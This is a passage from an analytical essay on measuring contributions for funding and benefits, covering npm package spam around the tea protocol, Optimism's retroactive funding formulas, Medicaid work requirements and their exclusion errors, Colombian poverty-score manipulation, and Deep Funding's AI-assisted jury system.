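tea had some defenses. Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, report that the exact formula is unpublished but that it uses a logarithmic scale and depends largely on the number of dependents. A package can pass on only a fixed share of its influence, divided evenly among its dependencies. tea also watches for sudden changes in the tree of packages that depend on a registered one, though Wyss and colleagues doubt that this would catch a spammer who publishes slowly enough to look natural.

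A logarithmic scale limits what one package can earn, but it also rewards spreading fake dependents across many packages. If the reward were the base-10 logarithm of the number of dependents, 10,000 fake dependents of a single package would earn 4 units. Splitting them evenly among 100 packages would earn 2 units per package, or 200 in total. Another ranking method might do better, but none resists spam unless the ranker works to detect it, as *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) points out.

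### What the spammers did

In February 2024 tea opened a trial version in which users earned points that tea would convert into tokens at launch. It reported nearly 200,000 sign-ups in the first week. Some users began by submitting tea.yaml files to other people's projects, hoping to claim those projects. According to Socket, a software security company, Howell called this "disgusting and counter productive".

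Others published packages of their own. That spring the security firm Phylum found about 14,000 packages registered with tea across several registries, the public libraries that programmers download packages from. The JavaScript registry, npm, was the worst affected, with new packages reaching seven times the usual daily number. In April another firm, Sonatype, counted about 15,000 spam packages on npm.

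*Massive Automated Spam Campaign Abuses GitHub to Flood npm Registry* (Gooding, 2024) describes a script that, by July, was issuing a new release every day at 3:10 a.m. and triggering the publication of another package. The five busiest publishing days on npm that year had all fallen within the two waves of tea spam, with a peak of 85,426 package versions on April 8.

Wyss and colleagues made the most careful count, using a March 2025 copy of npm that covered almost 3.9 million packages. They counted a package as likely spam if it dated from 2024 or later, had no more than 350 downloads a week (a level that automated systems alone can produce), and either contained a tea.yaml file or depended on other tea spam. They then applied these criteria to other tea-related packages by the same publishers. In total, they found 207,101 likely spam packages. Of the 50,953 packages registered directly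 with tea, 98.6% were likely spam.

The filter's overall result looks sound. Removing the suspected spam also removed the huge spike in new packages in early 2024, and only 2.7% of the suspected packages had a unique file structure, compared with 74% of the apparently legitimate ones. The suspected packages came from just 5,442 accounts, an average of 38 each. The filter probably caught some honest beginners whose packages nobody uses yet, and it misses old packages that their owners repurposed. On RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, for example, the owner of a six-year-old package added a tea.yaml file to profit from it.

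In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reported more than 150,000 packages, including circular chains of dependencies like the ring in the table. AWS says the campaign had "expanded exponentially" since Sonatype counted 15,000. That is doubtful, because Wyss and colleagues had found more than 200,000 eight months earlier, most of them apparently published in early 2024. Much of the tenfold rise probably came from better detection.

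DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports the highest estimate, Phylum's figure of 613,000 to 667,000 tea spam packages among the 890,000 new packages published over six months in 2024. That is about three times the count by Wyss and colleagues, who included only packages they could link to a tea.yaml file through dependencies or a shared publisher. The true number is uncertain, but all three counts exceed 100,000.

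### Who paid for it

teaRank became a poor guide to useful software, which is the kind of damage Goodhart's law describes, but most of the harm fell on people who had never used teaRank. RubyGems had to block accounts and tighten its publishing limits, and the clean-up delayed updates to its index. Gooding's colleagues at Socket discovered the July wave because it was slowing down their own systems. Anyone who installed one of the spam packages could end up downloading many more through its dependencies. In March 2025, npm was still hosting 93.8% of the spam that Wyss and colleagues had identified.

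tea had little reason to count these costs when it designed the reward, since registries store packages for free. A funder that pays by formula can therefore impose work on every organization that keeps the records the formula reads.

Meanwhile, few of the maintainers tea was meant to help had joined. Seven of the roughly 16,300 npm packages with more than 100,000 downloads a week had registered. Wyss and colleagues note that hundreds of thousands of legitimate packages depend on those seven, so the score could identify important software when it was registered.

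### tea in 2026

tea stopped distributing rewards for the affected period in November 2025 and promised new rules against spam. It launched its token, TEA, on June 4, 2026. In the first official hour of trading the price fell by 75%. A week later it was 86% below what buyers had paid in a public sale the previous September, and people who had collected points for two years were still waiting to learn whether they would receive any tokens. By then, *What happened to tea* found, the protocol's own code had received no changes since February, apart from work by a single contributor on borrowed blockchain software.

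The launch failed partly for reasons unrelated to measuring contributions. Buyers from the public sale could sell all their tokens at once, and tea had supplied the market with only 2% of the tokens. The wider crypto market also fell that week.

The Tea Association, the Swiss nonprofit that runs the network, still planned to use teaRank. In a disclosure document dated May 2026, it reserved 15% of all tokens for maintainers and the most important dependencies. About a month after the launch, CoinGecko's *Tea Protocol* valued the full supply at $3.4 million, which made the maintainers' share worth about $510,000. The Association plans to pay out community allocations over roughly five years, so at that price maintainers would together get about $100,000 a year. tea had raised about $17 million from venture investors.

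The risk section of the same document discusses software bugs, regulation and falling demand at length but leaves out package spam. To keep cheats off its list of trial users, the Association checked people's identities and looked for signs of duplicate accounts. These checks can stop one person from posing as fifty, but they can't show whether a verified person's packages are useful.

### Optimism's voters and the flat awards

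Optimism, which develops software for running blockchains on top of Ethereum, tried several ways of paying for open-source work in the same years. It used retroactive funding, which pays projects for benefits they have already produced, on the theory that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. It set aside 850 million of its own OP tokens for this. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, an academic study, puts the total for the first four rounds at more than $100 million.

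At first, selected community members called badgeholders voted on individual projects. They had to name an amount for each of about 200 projects in the second round and more than 600 in the third. A project in the third round needed at least 17 votes to receive anything, so borderline projects campaigned for votes. The big rounds turned into popularity contests, according to *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a review by Open Source Observer, the data group that later wrote Optimism's formulas.

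For the fifth round, in 2024, Optimism gave each voter a single category of 20 to 30 projects. This made the task manageable, but the awards came out nearly equal. The review's author, replying to a question from memory, attributed this to voters who liked to give every useful project 1–2% of the money and were wary of giving any project more than 10%. Since each award followed the median vote, a small project might get 1–2% and a large one only 3–5%. A large project could therefore have received more, perhaps 5–10%, by entering as five small ones.

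Splitting up this way is gaming even if every part does honest work. The flat awards also penalized groups that had combined. Protocol Guild, a collective of Ethereum developers, had received more than anyone else across the rounds, but its representative complained that its rewards were still too small for its impact.

In the fourth round, Optimism had instead asked badgeholders to vote on metrics. Voters found this much easier, and most thought it fair that the money was concentrated on a few leading projects. In *Retro Funding 2025*, Optimism announced that formulas would take over and admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence that the rewards had caused significant growth.

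### Three formulas for the same data

From February to July 2025, Optimism ran two programs that paid monthly, each with a budget of up to 8 million OP. One paid for applications on its network of blockchains, and the other paid for programming tools. Badgeholders chose a formula for each program and no longer voted on projects.

In *Retro Funding S7*, Carl Cervone (cerv1.eth), co-founder of Open Source Observer, offered three formulas for the applications. All three used the money deposited in an application, its transactions, the fees its users paid and its number of active users. They differed mainly in how much weight they gave to adoption, growth and retention. Adoption is a measure's value this month, growth is its increase since last month (or zero if it fell), and retention is the lower of the two months' values. The Superscale formula gave most weight to adoption, Acceleratooor to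 growth and Goldilocks to retention.

Three invented projects show how much the choice matters.

| Project | Users last month | Users this month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rising | 10 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Shrinking | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rising project ranks higher only on the growth measure. The shrinking project ranks higher on the other two, despite losing half its users, because neither deducts anything for a decline. Retention is the hardest to raise with a burst of fake activity, since the burst has to last two months to count. Growth is the easiest, because a project that alternated between 10 and 90 users would be credited with 80 new ones every second month without any lasting growth.

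Badgeholders could approve more than one formula. Goldilocks won with 53 approvals, ahead of Superscale with 36 and Acceleratooor with 16. In *Enhancing the Goldilocks Algorithm for Optimism Retro-Funding*, thechriscen objected that Goldilocks favored established projects over promising newcomers, as the table suggests.

For the programming tools, the voters chose a formula called Arcturus, which rewards widely used tools with many dependents. Like teaRank, it spreads credit through a dependency graph. But according to Cervone's *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*, the graph links tools to the applications and developers that use them, and the formula gives weight to economic activity. A hundred empty packages would bring very little economic activity. The program also had only 151 applicants, few enough for a person to look at each one.

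### Voting on the formulas

Optimism had hoped that voters would consider what kind of impact deserved a reward. Many told the organizers that they had instead picked the formula that was best for their favorite projects, according to *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*. The ballot made this easy, because it listed the top five projects in a simulation of each of the three formulas. The lists could only have been a rough guide, since Aave and Aerodrome appeared on all of them.

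Not everyone voted this way. One badgeholder said in the forum's *Retro Funding S7* thread that they chose Superscale and Arcturus on principle, because the program existed to reward demonstrated use. They also worried that nobody could yet see how the formulas would treat the actual applicants, since projects were still signing up.

Optimism then ended the votes on formulas. Badgeholders had found the technical trade-offs hard to understand, and the organizers thought changing formulas by vote made rewards less predictable. Open Source Observer continued to maintain the formulas under the Optimism Foundation's oversight, while voters still had a say in budgets and scope.

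That left a lot of power with one team. Even in 2025, it had been the only one allowed to propose formulas. In the discussion under *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process*, a participant called mel.eth had objected that whoever defines the method now has more influence than anyone else. Open Source Observer's data lead replied that the team wanted competitors, and pointed to its work with Deep Funding, a contest between models that estimate what each dependency is worth. The objection is still a good one, because an analyst who changes a weight changes every award, while a badgeholder who favors a friend's project has only one vote among many.

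### Were the weights secret?

Optimism planned to keep the weights in its formulas private until the end of the season so that projects could not optimize for them. In the discussion of *The Evolution of Retro Funding in 2025*, a forum user repeated this as fact, but a member of Open Source Observer said only that the formulas would become public "with some lag".

Any secrecy was brief. The ballot of February 26, 2025, showed each formula's weights in an image. After the first payment, Cervone wrote that the settings and weights were all in a public code repository, and *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding* invited anyone to test them and suggest changes. The first payment covered activity in February, which was almost over when the ballot appeared, so projects had little chance to tailor their work to the weights that month, but they could have done so in the remaining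 five months.

Publishing the weights let outsiders such as thechriscen criticize them, which residents of Hangzhou cannot do with their city's credit score. It does not show that anyone gamed the formula. Optimism could pause a formula if the typical project's results swung sharply from one month to the next, but this would miss a project that inflated its numbers gradually.

Optimism also cited Goodhart's law as a reason to keep changing its metrics. If a formula is stable enough for teams to plan around, they can also game it. But recipients had complained that the rules of the voting rounds kept changing, and what they liked best about the formulas was regular, predictable payment.

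### Did the money follow value?

The organizers judge the formulas a success. They cite mostly positive feedback, some recipients' view that data was more credible than votes, and improvements to the formulas during the season, such as when Open Source Observer began to weight some dependencies more heavily than others. This evidence suggests that the program ran better, but not that the most valuable projects got the most money. The organizers concede that measuring the quality of activity remains an open problem.

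Deposits in the applications that took part grew by $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. But two of them, Uniswap and Morpho, together gained more than $1 billion, so deposits in the rest fell by about $235 million. The comparison is also partly circular, because the formula paid projects for having large deposits. Other grants were running at the same time, and there was no control group. Funding a random half of the borderline applicants would have given much better evidence of whether the payments increased deposits.

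There is little independent evidence, and most of it concerns the earlier votes. The social choice study found significant shortcomings in how Optimism combined badgeholders' votes, which supports the decision to change the system but doesn't test its replacement. In the forum thread *Season 7*, one participant argued that the fourth round, which used metrics, had ranked projects no better than the rounds that followed, and that people preferred it because the awards were less equal. That is one person's opinion, but it identifies a real problem with using satisfaction as evidence, since voters may like unequal awards regardless of which projects receive the most.

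Optimism paused the program before anyone could settle the question. *Season 9*, published on January 8, 2026, announced that retroactive funding would stop for at least 12 months so the organization could concentrate on its core software and business customers. Optimism said it might use some or all of the remaining 775 million OP for other purposes. *Guide to Season 9* added that the Foundation would not propose any retroactive funding in that season or the next. Optimism attributed the pause to a change of strategy, not a failure of the formulas.

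## What happens when public support depends on recorded activity?

When Optimism paused its grants, software projects lost some extra income. The stakes are much higher in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, many adults will need a record of recent activity to get or keep their insurance, and states must introduce the requirement by January 1, 2027. Each person passes or fails, usually based on 80 hours of activity a month, which serves as a proxy for taking part in society.

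People can fail such a test because they did not do the 80 hours, or because they did them but could not prove it. Failures of the second kind are exclusion errors. A list of people who lost their insurance does not show why each person failed, so separating the two groups requires checking what people were actually doing.

### What counts, and who is exempt

The Medicaid work requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 who get coverage through the expansion that most states adopted after 2010, or through similar state programs. It will affect roughly 18.5 million people, according to Whitehead's *Final Rules for Medicaid Work Requirements Are Out* (2026).

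*Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, lists the ways people can meet the requirement. They can do 80 hours a month of paid work, community service or a work program, or a mixture of these. They can also study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A consultant who earns $580 in one morning therefore meets the requirement for the month, while a volunteer with 79 recorded hours and no income does not.

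The federal list of exemptions includes pregnant women, people the state considers medically frail, parents and other carers of children under 14, carers of disabled people, Native Americans, veterans with a total disability rating, and people in addiction treatment. States may also make short-term exceptions, for example for people in hospital or in a county with high unemployment. Houghton (2026) points out in *Medicaid Work Rule Leaves Homeless People in the Cold* that homeless people are not on the federal list.

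Care therefore excuses people from the requirement, but doesn't count towards the 80 hours. A father who stays at home with his son is exempt until the boy turns 14. After that he has to do 80 hours of some other activity, even if the boy needs as much help as before.

### How a state checks

CMS published the full regulation, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals*, in June 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual public comment beforehand. Its most important protection requires states to search the data they already have before asking anyone for paperwork.

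Suppose a woman qualified last time by working 80 hours a month, but the state can't find a record of her hours at renewal. The state must first check whether she is exempt, and then whether she qualifies in some other way, such as through her income or a college course. It can send her a notice only if both checks fail, and she then has 30 days to reply. If she doesn't show that she qualifies or is exempt, she loses her insurance, though she may reapply at any time.

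States also choose whether new applicants must have met the requirement for one, two or three consecutive months right before they apply. Someone with irregular shifts could easily pass in a state that checks one month and fail in a state that checks three.

From 2028, states must generally ask for documents when their data don't settle the matter and documents are reasonably available. CMS's examples are pay stubs, class schedules and a letter from a community organization stating the volunteer's hours. That letter is the same kind of evidence as the certificates that South Korean universities could not check. CMS acknowledges that somebody who provides unpaid care for disabled parents at home is unlikely to have any document. It tells states to accept other information in such cases, but each state decides what is good enough.

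To estimate postage costs, CMS assumed that states could not verify 8 million of about 20 million people from data. So even with the automatic checks, two in five people would have to answer a letter to stay insured.

### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas was the first state to remove people from Medicaid for not reporting required activity. Starting in June 2018, it required adults aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours of activity each month unless they were exempt. At first they could report only through a website, which closed every night from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. Anyone who missed three months in a calendar year lost their insurance for the rest of that year. About 18,000 people had lost their insurance by December, roughly a quarter of those subject to the requirement. A federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

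The state's records could not show how many of the 18,000 had been idle. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, came closer to an answer with a telephone survey of about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states, some interviewed in 2016 and others in late 2018. They compared Arkansans in the targeted age group with younger and older Arkansans, and with people of the same age in states without a requirement. If insurance coverage fell only in the targeted group, the requirement was the likely cause.

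The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. More than 95% of the people the requirement targeted already did enough to qualify or should have been exempt, and a third of them had heard nothing about it.

People may exaggerate their hours to an interviewer, and the 95% describes everyone the policy targeted, not just those who lost their insurance. People who did too little were presumably more likely to lose it. But the survey is much better evidence than the state's list, because it measured activity independently of the reporting website. If only 5% of the group did too little, it is hard to explain by inactivity why a quarter lost their insurance.

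### Georgia's expensive front door

Georgia made its activity requirement a condition of a new program, so it did not remove people from existing coverage. Pathways to Coverage opened in July 2023 to adults below the poverty line who could show 80 hours of qualifying activity a month. The state expected to enroll about 25,000 people in the first year but enrolled fewer than 5,000. Around 7,500 were enrolled in May 2025.

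The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found in 2025 that the program had spent $54.2 million on administration since late 2020 and $26.1 million on medical care. Two thirds of the money had gone to running the program. Some of the administrative spending was for start-up costs, such as new software, which would have looked more reasonable with 25,000 members. The state also blamed a delay of about two years while it fought the Biden administration in court over the requirement.

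Low enrollment is harder to interpret than a removal. Some people never heard of the program, some gave up on the application, and some didn't have 80 hours. Georgia also began with no exemption for parents, so a mother at home with a toddler failed the test because of how the state defined a contribution, and better paperwork would not have helped her. The state later changed this for parents of young children and replaced monthly reporting with yearly checks.

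### The first results from Nebraska and Montana

Nebraska introduced Medicaid work rules early under the new federal law, in May 2026 for applicants and in July for people already enrolled. The rules apply to about 70,000 adults. A state spokesperson called the start "very successful" and told NPR that 93% of existing enrollees had kept their coverage (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026).

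ABC News' *US gives states another 6 months before they have to remove people* (2026) reports that the other 7%, 533 people, lost their insurance at renewal in July and August. The state found that 43 of them did not meet the requirement. The remaining 490 (92%) had not supplied the information it asked for.

Joan Alker concludes in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) that the vast majority lost coverage because of red tape, not because they weren't working. The first claim is correct, but the second doesn't follow from the data. Someone who didn't reply might be a cook who works 50 hours a week and never opened the letter, or someone who did nothing that month and saw no point in replying. Arkansas's experience makes the cook more likely. Nebraska would have to contact the 490 people to find out.

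The federal government had expected paperwork to cause a smaller share of the losses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that CMS projected 15% of enrollees would lose coverage, 9% because they failed to meet the requirement and 6% because of administrative barriers. Paperwork would therefore account for 40% of the losses, compared with 92% in Nebraska. Two months in one small state are not enough to reject the projection, but the gap is large.

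It is unclear how many applicants were refused coverage because of the requirement. Nebraska's figures show that at least 1,090 people, including both applicants and enrollees, lost or were refused coverage because of it. Another 4,434 applicants could not enroll for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained. Some of them may have earned too much to qualify.

Of the 2,449 people who renewed because of their activity, 97% qualified by earning at least $580 a month, and about 70 qualified through recorded hours or study. Income is easy to look up, which probably kept many workers from losing their insurance, but relying on it makes the test mostly a check on wages. Community service is on the list of activities but had almost no effect on the result.

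The exemptions depend on somebody recognizing that they apply. Eli McCreary of Omaha, aged 64, had diabetes, lung disease and a new diagnosis of kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured. McCreary said a call center worker then told him he had not done the required work. He canceled a scan and put off a cancer appointment by a month. On these facts, he appears to have clearly qualified for the medical exemption.

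In Montana, about 71,000 people were subject to the Medicaid work requirement when checks began in July, and the state could remove people from coverage starting in October. By December 3 it had published no data on how many people had lost coverage, according to Marketplace's *Montana enacted Medicaid work requirements in October. Here's how it's going* (2026). One letter told people they didn't need to do anything until their next review, but also told them to send unspecified paperwork within 30 days. Some of the computer systems meant to find exemptions automatically may not be running until late 2027. The state had asked for more than 60 extra staff, hired about half, and then lost most of those. Officials nevertheless told lawmakers in September that the rollout was going well (Bolton, *State health officials say Medicaid work requirement rollout is going well*, 2026).

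### The option to wait until July

On November 13, 2026, CMS gave states the option of a "hold harmless" period for the Medicaid work requirement until June 30, 2027. States that take it must still assess everyone, but they will not refuse or remove people solely for failing the requirement. They have until December 11 to decide, according to CBS News' *It's the paperwork, not the work, causing enrollees to lose Medicaid*. By November 20, four states, including Connecticut and California, planned to delay enforcement, as Casolo (2026) reported in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*.

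The delay is a rare chance to measure exclusion errors. A state that waits will have a list of people who would have lost their insurance, and will still be in contact with them. It could telephone a random sample and find out how many had worked, studied or been too ill to do either. The sample would somewhat overstate the problem, since people have less reason to answer a letter when ignoring it has no consequences. Still, no state that enforces the requirement from January could make such a clean comparison.

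The requirement may not survive in its present form. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and plan to repeal it, though Trump could veto the repeal. A federal court in Boston has also ruled that medically frail people should not have to meet it.

Forecasts made before the delay vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office expected 5.3 million more uninsured people by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The Urban Institute, a research group, expected between 4.9 and 10.1 million people to lose Medicaid by 2028, as cited in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026). The second range extends higher partly because it counts people who lose Medicaid but find other insurance, and because it includes the effect of more frequent reviews.

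### Does the requirement get people into work?

Supporters of work requirements have aims beyond shrinking the program. In the regulation, CMS argues that work, study and volunteering reduce isolation and build self-sufficiency, and that Medicaid for able-bodied adults should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout". It also wants to put seniors, children and disabled people first. The requirements have precedent in food assistance and cash welfare. Many people also think it is fair to ask something of those who receive public money and are able to work.

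Unlike the fairness argument, the argument about self-sufficiency depends on employment figures. CMS cites many studies in which people with jobs are healthier than people without them. It also accepts that the link runs both ways, since healthy people find it easier to hold a job. The studies therefore can't establish that requiring work would make anybody healthier.

In Arkansas, the first survey found no rise in employment in the targeted group relative to the others. Sommers and colleagues (2020) reported a second survey, from late 2019, that also found no rise over 18 months. By then most of the lost coverage had come back because the court had stopped the policy. Among people in the age group who had lost Medicaid in the previous year, half had serious trouble paying medical debts and 64% had put off taking medication because of the cost.

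If more than 95% of the targeted people already qualified, the requirement could push at most one person in twenty into new activity, so its effect could hardly have been large. A small effect is harder to rule out, because the policy lasted less than a year and a telephone survey could miss it.

Research on food assistance found a similar pattern. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray and colleagues, 2023) compared people in Virginia just under and just over 50, the age at which the work requirement stopped applying. The requirement cut participation in the program by 53% among the people it covered, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out. The study found no effect on employment.

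Supporters' best evidence for work requirements comes from cash welfare. A 2022 CBO review concluded that the requirements there had substantially raised employment in the year after people entered the program. Those programs often helped with job searches, training or child care as well. CMS encourages states to connect people with jobs and training, but sending people a letter to request proof of 80 hours provides neither.

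### A small error, repeated

From January 2027, states must review these adults' eligibility every six months. Until now, they could review it no more than once a year (Kozminski, 2026, *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations*). More frequent reviews catch changes sooner but also create more opportunities for error.

Suppose a million people always meet the requirement, but each review wrongly fails 3% of them. At the first review, 30,000 people lose support. If reviews happen every six months, the chance of passing all four in two years is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, so almost 115,000 people lose support at least once. With yearly reviews, the number would be 59,100.

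| Wrongly failed at each review | Lost support at least once after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| 6% | 11.6% | 21.9% | 46.1% |

The 3% error rate is hypothetical but plausible. The 490 people in Nebraska who lost coverage because of missing information were about 6% of those due for renewal, so a 3% error rate would mean that about half of them had qualified.

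The calculation assumes that errors are random. If every review failed the same 30,000 people, perhaps because they have no fixed address, the total would stay at 3%, but those people would lose their support repeatedly. Reality is probably somewhere in between. A program can therefore have a low overall error rate and still hardly work for one group.

Now suppose that 50,000 of the million don't meet the requirement, and that a review catches 80% of them. The first review rightly removes 40,000 people and wrongly removes 28,500 of the other 950,000. About two in five removals are wrong, even though the review is right about 97% of the people who meet the requirement, because they far outnumber those who don't.

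### Colombia's poverty score

Officials in Colombia had the opposite incentive, and their errors mostly gave benefits to people who did not qualify. In the 1990s, local governments began interviewing poor households about matters such as housing and schooling, and the country used the answers to calculate a poverty score from 0 to 100. In towns, families scoring below 47 could get subsidized health insurance and other benefits.

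Camacho and Conover (2011) plotted households' poverty scores year by year in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. At first the distribution was smooth across the eligibility cutoff. After local officials received the scoring formula, many households scored just below the cutoff and far fewer just above it. Poverty doesn't change abruptly at an administrative threshold, so somebody must have been adjusting the answers. The method can't identify which families had false scores, but it shows manipulation without a confession or an inspection.

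Putting so many families just on the eligible side of the line takes knowledge of the formula. Some families may have hidden a refrigerator from the interviewer, but that alone would not explain the pattern. The cliff was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which suggests that politicians or their staff were handing out eligibility in the hope of votes. Some had earlier timed the interviews around elections. The government later replaced the score and kept the new formula secret.

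The direction of the errors seems to depend on who fills in the record and what they stand to gain. A Colombian official who changed an answer could please a voter. The staff who falsified volunteer hours in Meritown had a quota to meet. In Nebraska, the applicant has to complete the record, and a caseworker gains nothing by filling in what is missing. A state could make both kinds of error by accepting letters from friendly charities while losing the forms of people with real jobs.

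### Volunteering for the right to stay in Britain

Britain has considered an even larger reward for volunteering. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office held a consultation, *A Fairer Pathway to Settlement*, on doubling migrants' usual wait for permanent residence ("settlement") from five years to ten. Volunteering could shorten the wait by three to five years, and a high income by five or seven.

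Tax records can confirm an income, but the Home Office would probably have to rely on a charity's signature to confirm volunteering. That signature would be worth at least three years to the volunteer.

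## Can AI models judge contributions better than counts do?

An official who receives a charity's letter confirming 200 hours of volunteering learns very little about what the volunteer did. A model judge, meaning an AI model that rates or compares contributions in place of a person or a fixed formula, could examine the work itself. Unlike a count of changes or links, it could detect that a proposed software change only adds a word to the introduction, or that a hundred linked packages are all empty.

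This kind of reading is already cheap. Allan Niemerg, who helps run the Deep Funding contest, needed to know which packages 98 software projects really used. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg describes having a small AI model search the projects' code to check 13,099 listed dependencies, for $10 to $15 in total. The model discarded most of them, often because they were packages that only another dependency needed. (Niemerg reports that it discarded 79% and kept 5,314, but 5,314 is 41% of the total, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

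Detecting that a package is unused is much easier than deciding what share of a grant a useful one deserves. Deep Funding is the most developed attempt to have models decide those shares.

### How Deep Funding divides money

Deep Funding pays for the software that Ethereum, a large blockchain network, relies on. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin provided the first $250,000. According to Gitcoin, a platform that runs grant rounds for open-source software, $170,000 was for projects and $80,000 for people who built models. Experts cannot rate thousands of packages, but they may be able to compare a few pairs well, and models could extend their judgment to the rest.

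The organizers start with a dependency graph, which for Ethereum covers roughly 40,000 dependencies. Anyone can enter a model that gives each project a weight, its share of the credit. Human jurors judge which project in a random pair is more valuable to Ethereum, and by what factor. The organizers compare each model's weights with the jurors' answers and pay the projects according to the model or models that fit best.

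If a juror says that project A is r times as valuable as project B, and a model gives them weights of w_A and w_B, the contest measures the model's error as

error = (ln(w_A / w_B) − ln r)²

Suppose the juror answers 5. A model that gives A 20% and B 5%, a ratio of 4, has an error of 0.05. A model that gives them 20% and 10%, a ratio of 2, has an error of 0.84. The organizers add up each model's errors over all the comparisons, and the model with the lowest total wins.

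This procedure doesn't require a model to read any code. One contestant, duemelin, deliberately avoided outside evidence about the projects and fitted an entry to the contest's own data and scoring formula (*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*). This was a sensible way to compete, because the contest rewards predicting the jurors. So a good score is evidence of value only if the jurors' answers are also evidence of value.

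### What the jurors' answers were worth

The trial run collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over nine months. When two jurors compared the same projects, they disagreed 40% of the time about which should rank higher, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

Suppose each pair has a right answer and every juror finds it with the same probability, p. Two jurors then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 40% when p is about 72%. A majority of three jurors would be right 81% of the time and a majority of nine 93%, so the solution would be to add jurors. But some of the disagreement probably came from different ideas of what matters to Ethereum, and for that part, adding jurors would only show which idea is more popular.

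Jurors also gave large factors, with a median of 5. But in the single set of weights that best fitted all the comparisons, Niemerg found a median ratio between projects of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors overestimated differences roughly threefold, partly because they had no reference point for a reasonable factor.

That conclusion is too strong, because disagreement about which project to favor would shrink the ratio even if nobody exaggerated. If every juror answered 5, but 72% of answers favored one project and 28% the other, averaging the logarithms would give a ratio of about 2. Most of the gap could therefore be another effect of the 40% disagreement.

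One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once Niemerg had reconciled this answer with the others, Solidity received roughly a quarter of the funding. The juror may not have intended this, since the app didn't show how an answer would affect the funding.

The rule for combining answers matters too. *Deep Funding*, a participant's notes, reports that in the pilot a formula designed to give extreme answers less influence allocated 30% to the repository of proposals for changing Ethereum, a share that jurors did not find reasonable. The notes add that nobody has defined success, so there is no way to test whether Deep Funding allocates money better than a committee would.

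### From a contest to a prediction market

Like tea, the contest was open to spam. A model builder could enter many versions under different names and collect a prize if one happened to fit. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta give this as one reason for replacing the contest with a prediction market, where traders risk their own money. Traders can also limit themselves to the projects they know about.

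Each project has a token that eventually pays out the weight the jurors give the project. If the token costs 3 cents and a trader's model predicts that the jurors will settle on 4%, the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Each token's price becomes its project's share of the money.

Gitcoin's community approved $350,000 for the first round to work this way. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a progress report by the organizers, lists a weight of 3.1% for go-ethereum, a program for running the network. That weight would bring the project $10,850. A second market estimates how much of a project's value comes from its own work. If that market settled at 80%, go-ethereum would keep $8,680, and a third market would divide the other $2,170 among its dependencies.

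A project that buys its own tokens at an inflated price overpays the traders who sell them, so the organizers argue that manipulation strengthens the market. But the higher price also gets the project a larger grant. Suppose it pushes its price from 1 cent to 2 cents, paying 1.5 cents on average for tokens that turn out to be worth 1 cent. It loses half a cent per token and its grant rises by $3,500, so it profits if it needs to buy fewer than 700,000 tokens, which would cost $10,500. At the time of the progress report, all trades in the round totaled $1,500. Yeung and colleagues would let a jury's assessment override a suspicious price, which would help if the jury picked the right projects to check.

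Prices can also reflect the jurors' prejudices, because traders are paid for predicting what jurors will answer. Yeung and colleagues suggest keeping the jurors' identities secret, so that traders can't predict individual biases and have to estimate true value instead. But a trader who suspects that experts in general favor famous projects can profit from that bias without knowing who the jurors are.

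People still make some of the most important decisions. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, chooses which jurors' comparisons count. The operators also added Deep Funding's own code to the list of projects eligible for money.

### Jurors who see the model's answer first

Getting experts to take part was harder than building the models. After a public launch that Buterin promoted, only about 20 people completed all the questions in the new app. According to the progress report, there were 200 comparisons among the 98 main projects, which form 4,753 possible pairs.

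Niemerg tried to make the task easier with AI. The app shows jurors a summary of each project, which was their favorite feature, and a recommended answer with a short explanation. Niemerg first simulated the ten most active jurors to produce these recommendations. The simulated jurors tended to pick option A, and to answer with round numbers such as 5 whatever the underlying weights implied.

To correct the model's biases, Niemerg gave it an answer calculated from an existing ranking and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. The biases shrank, but the explanation a juror reads is now mostly an argument for a number that came from the ranking.

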